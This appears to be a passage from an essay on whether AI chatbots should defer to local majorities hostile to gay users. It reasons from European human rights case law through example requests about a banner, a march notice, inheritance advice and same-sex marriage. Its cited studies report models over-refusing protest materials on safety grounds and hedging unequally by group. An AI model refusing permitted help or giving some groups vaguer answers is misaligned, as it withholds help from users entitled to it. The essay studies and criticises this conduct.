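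The word "illegal" matters because, if national law does not protect gay people from discrimination, that safeguard may not help them. Claude would then have to rely on the constitution's more general commitments to fairness and people's welfare. The constitution also asks Claude to treat ethics as an open field of inquiry, with "calibrated uncertainty" between moral positions. In *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an ‘Ongoing Inquiry’*, rickmossart found that phrase too weak to guide such an influential technology. A March 2026 commentary from the University of Oxford suggested a "more human rights-oriented approach" with explicit requirements, although its example was the use of Claude in armed conflict.

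Google's guidelines for its Gemini app, first published in 2024, are similar. On divisive topics, Gemini should give a balanced account of several points of view unless the user asks for a particular one. It should not produce statements that dehumanise people or advocate discrimination against them because of a legally protected characteristic. Like Anthropic's rule, the guidelines don't specify which country's law decides who is protected.

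### Do models follow the rules?

OpenAI calls its rules a target and acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow them. Training can fall behind a change in the rules, teach something the company did not intend, or miss situations that arise only in real use. The company published a set of test scenarios with its March 2026 article and reported that newer models complied more often. It attributed a small part of the improvement to judging older models by newer rules.

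Outside researchers have found gaps too. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own published rules. Software generated requests to test each statement, and AI models, including the developers' own, judged the responses. Compliance differed by up to 20% between developers. Satisfying a judge that is the company's own model is a low standard, since the judge may share the faults of the model it assesses. A good overall score could also hide poor treatment of a small group, because few of the test requests would involve that group in a country where most people are hostile to it.

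## Should an AI system defer to a local majority that is hostile to a minority?

The European Court of Human Rights cases against Russia suggest that a chatbot may let local opinion shape its tone, its examples and the way it handles open policy choices, but should not give members of a group less help or less information because most people in the country dislike them. No judgment of the Court settles the question, however, and the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not fully settle it.

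This rule is an inference. The judgments bind states and the rule is meant for companies, so it needs an argument of its own.

### Deriving the rule

In *Bayev*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted popular support as a reason to extend rights but not to narrow them (§ 70), and refused to let a majority's predisposed bias justify unequal treatment (§ 68). Neither holding gives anyone a right to a chatbot's help, but *Vallianatos* helps here because once Greece had created civil unions, it had to justify excluding same-sex couples from them. Similarly, a developer does not have to offer help with slogans or wills, but if it offers that help to the public, it needs a reason to refuse gay users. Other people's bias was not a sufficient reason in *Smith and Grady*.

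*Fedotova* leaves room for local opinion by giving states a wide margin of appreciation over the form of legal recognition (§ 188), but little over whether to grant it (§ 187). Similarly, a model that adopts a more formal tone or uses local examples changes the form of its help without giving the user less of it. A developer may also refuse requests for reasons that apply to everyone, for instance because a slogan calls for violence.

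Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, make the closest existing proposal to a margin of appreciation for AI. They argue that aggregated human preferences are the wrong target for training, and that developers should set a fixed floor of competence within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above that floor, models could adapt to local language, conventions and legitimate value tradeoffs. But the floor does not include equal treatment. A model that told two women "I don't advise same-sex couples" would be accurate, honest and, in many countries, lawful. Kazeev and Phan could criticise the model for being unhelpful, but their floor gives them no basis for objecting that it refuses this couple help it gives to others.

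*Justice After Identity* (2026) also argues that majority preference can conflict with the protection of minorities, and that preferences are evidence for alignment, not its final standard. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) proposes avoiding a "Tyranny of the Majority" with voting methods that look for consensus while protecting minority viewpoints. Better voting methods would help with many disagreements, but whether a gay user got an answer would still depend on a vote, which the rule does not allow.

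### Four requests

In a hypothetical country, 69% of people disapprove of homosexuality, the law does not recognise same-sex couples, and speech about homosexuality is lawful. A general-purpose chatbot there helps people with posters, official letters and legal questions.

If a user wants a banner that reads "Homosexuality is normal", the slogan for which a magistrate fined Nikolay Bayev, the model should design it as readily as it would a banner for a farmers' protest. The model does not have to agree with the slogan, because the user will be the one holding the banner. Local opinion affects whether the banner will persuade anyone. If many passers-by think gay people are ill, the model could suggest adding that the World Health Organization removed homosexuality from its list of diseases in 1990.

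A model could also comply but add a note that most people in the country disagree. In *Bayev* the Court observed that Russian authorities could treat any statement without a negative tone as promotion (§ 75). A developer that required a disclaimer on this banner but not on others would apply much the same standard.

Another user asks for a notice to the city about a Pride march. The model should set out the date, route and expected numbers in the form the law requires, and check the deadline. It should help even though opponents may attack the marchers, which is the strongest reason to refuse. The model has no estimate of how many opponents will come, and in *Alekseyev* the Court did not let even a city ban a march without one (§ 75). Refusing would not make anyone safer, because the police learn from the notice that they need to be there. A good answer would describe the risks, include a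 request for police protection and leave the decision to the organisers.

Models do give safety as a reason for refusing similar requests. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the Oversight Board, an independent body of experts that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten commercial models by asking for flyers and poems that criticised governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of those about countries that restrict it. In one refusal, Claude Opus 4 said that protest materials could put people at risk. The Board warns that models' explanations for their refusals are not reliable, and the tests did not cover gay rights, but models could be similarly cautious about writing a march notice.

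The third request comes from two men who ask what will happen to their flat if one of them dies. The answer depends mostly on local law. The model should tell them that the survivor will not inherit as a spouse would, and explain wills, joint ownership, any tax on unrelated heirs and any share the law reserves for relatives. Local opinion matters only because hostile relatives may contest the will, so the couple should have it properly witnessed. A model that avoided the subject would withhold help with something that even the Russian government said was open to same-sex partners (*Fedotova*, § 197).

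In these three cases the size of the majority makes no difference. The answers would be the same if 31% disapproved, or 99%.

The last user asks whether the state should allow same-sex marriage, and here the model may give an even-handed answer. In *Alekseyev* the Court distinguished between holding a right and campaigning for it (§ 84). The users who want a banner and a march notice are campaigning, but this user wants a verdict on a right that, according to *Fedotova*, the Convention does not oblige states to grant (§ 165). The best arguments on both sides give him what he needs to decide. If he then asks for a speech in favour of same-sex marriage, he is campaigning too, and the model should write it.

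The model should present both sides of the policy debate, without giving the opponents 69% of the space, but it should not treat the worth of gay people as open to debate. It also should not present the claim that gay people endanger children as one side of a debate, because Russia failed to support that claim in two cases before the European Court of Human Rights.

The rule is also least certain here. The Court leaves marriage to states partly because of the wording of Article 12 and the limits of an international court's authority. Neither reason applies to a company, so a developer could have its model support same-sex marriage. The rule therefore permits an even-handed answer but does not require one. The model can reasonably choose which objections to explain at length based on local opinion. But if it supports same-sex marriage in Amsterdam and becomes neutral only where gay people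 are unpopular, it is deferring to the hostility.

### When the law forbids the answer

Suppose the country's parliament now bans favourable speech about homosexuality for audiences of all ages, as Russia's did in 2022. Unlike a survey of public opinion, this law can be used to penalise the company, its local staff and the user. That gives the company a reason to limit some answers, even if it neither shares nor defers to the hostility behind the law. The rule still applies to everything the law does not cover.

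Kazeev and Phan offer a workable method for such conflicts. They distinguish laws that require a model to omit something from laws that require it to assert something false. Their example of an omission is the European "right to be forgotten", under which search engines must remove certain results about people. They think companies will comply with such laws, and that the honest way to comply is to read the law as narrowly as possible and tell the user that it affected the answer. Where the law forbids telling the user, the company should publish a general description of the restrictions it applies in each country.

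Under this approach, the four requests come out differently:

- **The banner.** The model may have to decline. It should say that the law is the reason and warn that the user could face a penalty too. It should not say that homosexuality is abnormal.
- **The march notice.** A letter to city officials may not count as public promotion, in which case the model should still write it. If a court has declared the gay rights movement extremist, as Russia's Supreme Court did in 2023, the model should first warn the organisers that they could go to prison.
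- **The flat.** Nothing changes, because a will promotes nothing. A model that became evasive here would be extending the ban on its own account.
- **Same-sex marriage.** If the law allows only the arguments against, an answer containing only those would mislead the user by looking complete. The model should decline the whole question and explain why.

Some governments go further and require models to endorse particular claims. Kazeev and Phan think a company can then only obey or leave the market, and they observe that companies have done both. The rule counts against obeying if that means telling gay users they are inferior, but leaving also takes away the advice about the flat.

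A ban should have no effect outside the country that passed it. The Oversight Board sent its requests from an Australian internet address to models hosted mainly in the United States, and still found more refusals about restrictive countries. It could not establish the cause, which might be the training data, later training or deliberate restrictions. It recommends that companies publish the demands they receive from governments and give users a notice that names the country and the restriction. Some models it tested cited general policies against criticising named leaders but did not apply them to Donald Trump or King Charles III. Companies should therefore write these notices from their own records rather than rely on the model's explanation.

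*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes legal rules as a source of values for AI systems, and includes both constitutional and international law. A propaganda ban can be valid under a country's constitution and still breach international law, so a developer that uses law as its standard still has to decide which to follow and how much risk to accept for its staff.

### An unpopular church in a liberal city

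The rule should also protect people whom liberals dislike. Suppose a small church in a city that strongly supports gay rights asks an AI system for a leaflet against same-sex marriage. Most residents find the church's teaching offensive, and local raters would probably prefer a refusal.

The model should write the leaflet and write it well. The principle that a minority's rights cannot depend on the majority's acceptance began with *Barankevich*, a case about an evangelical congregation. European states may also adopt the church's position (*Fedotova*, § 165). If the model would write a speech supporting same-sex marriage in the hostile country without a disclaimer, it should not attach one to this leaflet.

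A model may decline some of the church's requests. In *Vejdeland*, the Court upheld the convictions of people whose leaflets, left in a Swedish school, partly blamed gay people for the spread of HIV. A model can apply a similar limit to both sides. It can argue that marriage should unite a man and a woman but decline to describe gay people as a disease. If a gay user asks it to describe the congregation as a cult of bigots, it should decline that too.

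The leaflet could help to take rights away from another minority if it persuaded enough voters, but the church is asking other citizens to agree with it, and they can answer. It would be different if the church wanted a chatbot for its public advice centre that refused to discuss wills with gay couples. Such a chatbot would withhold help from people because of who they are, and the rule would count against it even if every member of the church were sincere.

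### Companies and treaties

Unlike a state, a company has signed no human rights treaty and cannot imprison anyone. It also has its own freedom of expression, which may include the freedom to refuse to write things. Because of these differences, a gay user whom a chatbot turns away usually has no claim against the developer under the Convention.

But the rule relies on the Court's view of what counts as a good reason, which does not depend on who is acting. If soldiers' bias was a poor reason for an air force to dismiss Jeanette Smith, customers' bias would be a poor reason for an airline to do it. Many countries already apply this idea to private businesses through discrimination law. Under the UN's non-binding Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should also respect human rights, although lawyers disagree about whether this means that a company's rules on speech should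 follow international law. States can also have a duty to act against private prejudice. Lithuania lost *Beizaras and Levickas* because it failed to act against private individuals who threatened a gay couple.

The difference in power should affect how strictly the rule applies. A religious publisher's chatbot for questions about its own doctrine resembles a member of a club. A general assistant that millions of people use for official letters is closer to a public service, and there is less justification for it to turn some of them away.

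A user who gets a refusal can try another system or, with enough skill, run an openly available model on their own computer. This argument is stronger for companies than it was for Russia, which told Barankevich that he could worship indoors and Alekseyev that Moscow had gay clubs. But competing developers in a hostile country serve the same customers and may hire similar raters. Many products also run on the same few models, and the Oversight Board points out that users cannot easily detect differences between them. Choice weakens the case for the rule only where users can see how their options differ, and the two men with the flat may never learn that a married couple would have received a fuller answer.

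### The case for local and democratic control

The most serious objection is that the rule would have a handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, overrule the moral views of other societies. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026), a law professor at Peking University, notes that Claude operates in dozens of countries but a team in San Francisco determined its values. He praises Anthropic's constitution for its seriousness and openness, but argues that openness does not make it legitimate, because publishing a document does not make its authors accountable to the people it governs.

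Judge Wojtyczek's complaint in *Fedotova*, "no social transformation without representation", applies much more strongly to a company. Representatives of national parliaments elect the Strasbourg judges, who interpret a treaty that elected governments ratified. Voters do not elect a company's staff and cannot replace them or amend their rules. Even if the company is right about gay rights, people in the imagined country can reasonably ask who authorised it to settle the matter for them.

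Abiri argues that voluntary principles last only until they become inconvenient. He cites OpenAI, which announced personalised advertising in January 2026 after its chief executive had called advertising a last resort. A minority that depends on a foreign company's goodwill could lose its protection in the next update, without a vote or an appeal.

Abiri also cites evidence that the public can take part. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about a thousand Americans to contribute principles for an AI constitution. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public version showed less bias across nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's, and performed equally well on language and reasoning tasks. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly calls for public law to bind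 the rules companies set for their models, and for ways for affected people to contest those rules.

Others defend adaptation to local culture without relying on democracy. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) argues that people within a country agree substantially on many values while countries differ, so a single global standard hides real differences. Adapting to each individual would require a lot of data about every user, so culture is a useful level between the two. *Positive Alignment* (2026) warns that large AI systems with a single moral doctrine reproduce cultural hegemony, but adds that pluralism need not mean relativism.

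These arguments are strong on same-sex marriage and weaker on the other three requests. A model that designs the banner does not impose San Francisco's values on anyone, because the user chose the message and fellow citizens remain free to reject it. The company would exert more control if its model refused, because it would be deciding which citizens get help taking part in their own country's debate. The case for a cultural average also fails for a gay user in a hostile country, who is one of the people the average describes worst.

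Abiri's argument also counts against deferring to opinion. A survey or a pool of raters does not make a decision democratic, because nobody debates the question, represents the minority or answers for the result, and the company still decides how to turn the answers into behaviour. A public assembly would be better, but one in the imagined country might vote to exclude gay users, and an experiment with Americans cannot rule that out. Democracies usually adopt constitutions that protect minorities from such votes, and a public constitution for AI could do the same.

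The reply is incomplete, because somebody has to decide which questions are open. *Fedotova* established that Convention states must give same-sex couples some legal status, but a company working elsewhere would have to choose whether to treat that as settled. Public bodies would have a better claim than a company to make such choices, provided they could not vote to remove equal access to help.

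### Without a European consensus

In *Alekseyev*, *Bayev* and *Fedotova*, the Court could point to agreement among European states, but no comparable agreement exists worldwide. According to *Pride Month*, an update from ILGA World, an international federation of LGBTI organisations, 65 of the UN's 193 member states criminalised consensual same-sex acts in May 2026. The total had risen for the first time in almost a decade, after Burkina Faso introduced such a law and Trinidad and Tobago reversed a court ruling that had ended its ban. Saint Lucia decriminalised such acts, while Kazakhstan and Belarus adopted bans on sharing information about "non-traditional" orientations.

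The rule depends less on consensus than this suggests. Neither *Barankevich* nor the UN Human Rights Committee's decision on Irina Fedotova's posters relied on agreement among European states, and states on every continent have joined the Committee's treaty. The advice about the flat only explains current law. Disagreement among states matters most on marriage, where the rule already allows an even-handed answer.

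Some researchers want to use international human rights law as the standard. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) introduces a test of whether models can recognise violations in factual scenarios and connect them to the relevant law. The test relies mainly on UN treaties and guidance from the bodies that monitor them, because these have legal force whatever a population prefers. This avoids the problem with tests that reward a model for matching national surveys.

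Vazquez Llorente, Javed and Prabhakaran (2026) propose the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a target for training in *Can AI Agents Be Aligned with Human Rights?* The three Google researchers had two small models assess 100 simulated failures by AI agents, once under human rights principles and once under existing safety rules. In one case, an agent wrongly concluded that a surgical suture could be patented. The assessment under the safety rules led to a recommendation for legal disclaimers, while the one under the human rights principles also addressed whether a patent would keep patients from affordable treatment.

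The researchers also told the models to consider how vulnerable the affected people were and whether the harm could be undone. That would direct attention to gay users in a hostile country, but "heightened caution" could backfire if a model took it as a reason to refuse the march notice. For conflicts between rights, the researchers suggest that an agent might consult case law and "culturally-sensitive frameworks". Using such frameworks resembles applying a margin of appreciation and would need the same limit, or the agent could defer to the majority's hostility as part of the local culture.

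Human rights law cannot supply every answer. Celeste et al., in *Digital Constitutionalism*, point out that it offers only general principles for moderating online content and that courts interpret identical provisions differently. For example, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised states to open marriage to same-sex couples, but the Strasbourg Court has not required this.

### Judging without a hearing

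The Strasbourg judges took years over each of these cases. They read arguments from both sides and from outside groups, published their reasons and let dissenting judges reply. A chatbot has a few seconds and one message, so it seems poorly equipped to decide whether a society's view is a prejudice or a moral conviction.

There is good evidence for this worry. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, gave eleven models 144 scenarios in which a government restricted a right, each in eight languages. They scored the answers from 1 (strong rejection of the restriction) to 5 (strong endorsement). Most models were more willing to endorse restrictions in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5, an old model, scored 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Telling a model to act as a defender of government authority also shifted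 the scores substantially. Scenarios based on the European Convention produced similar patterns. The researchers used machine translation, which may explain some of the variation, but a model's answer about rights should not depend on the language of the question.

The rule requires the model to treat the request as it would treat a similar one from another group. The model does not have to determine why 69% disapprove, because their disapproval is no reason for a refusal, whether it comes from prejudice or sincere belief. Developers can check for equal treatment before release by changing the group and comparing the answers.

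Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2025), in *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, did this for national and ethnic groups. They put 4,738 questions about human rights, covering 205 identities, to seven models and recorded when a model failed to affirm a right or presented an opposing view. In four of the models, the rate of such responses depended significantly on which group the question named. For example, one model's answers affirmed the right of one group to return to their country but treated the same question as complex for another group. The study did not cover sexual orientation, but the same method would show whether two men get a vaguer answer about their flat than a man and a woman in the same legal position.

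The comparison has limits. If the law treats the partners in both couples as strangers, the right match for the two men is an unmarried opposite-sex couple, not a married one. Some refusals will also look neutral. *UDHRBench* (2026) tested four models against the Universal Declaration and found that their answers rarely rejected a right outright but tended to reach the wrong conclusion through reasonable-sounding arguments, such as that a person's consent could justify treatment that international law forbids absolutely. A refusal explained as avoiding divisive subjects out of respect for everyone may be similar, and only a comparison with the model's other answers would reveal it.

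Tests before release cannot replace a hearing for someone who has already been refused. *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future* describes the Board as a de facto human rights tribunal for Meta and shows that a company can submit some of its decisions to outside review. The Board's binding decisions concern individual posts on Meta's platforms. A similar body for chatbots could look at patterns of refusals, hear from the groups affected and publish its reasons, but its review would come too late to help someone planning a march for next week.
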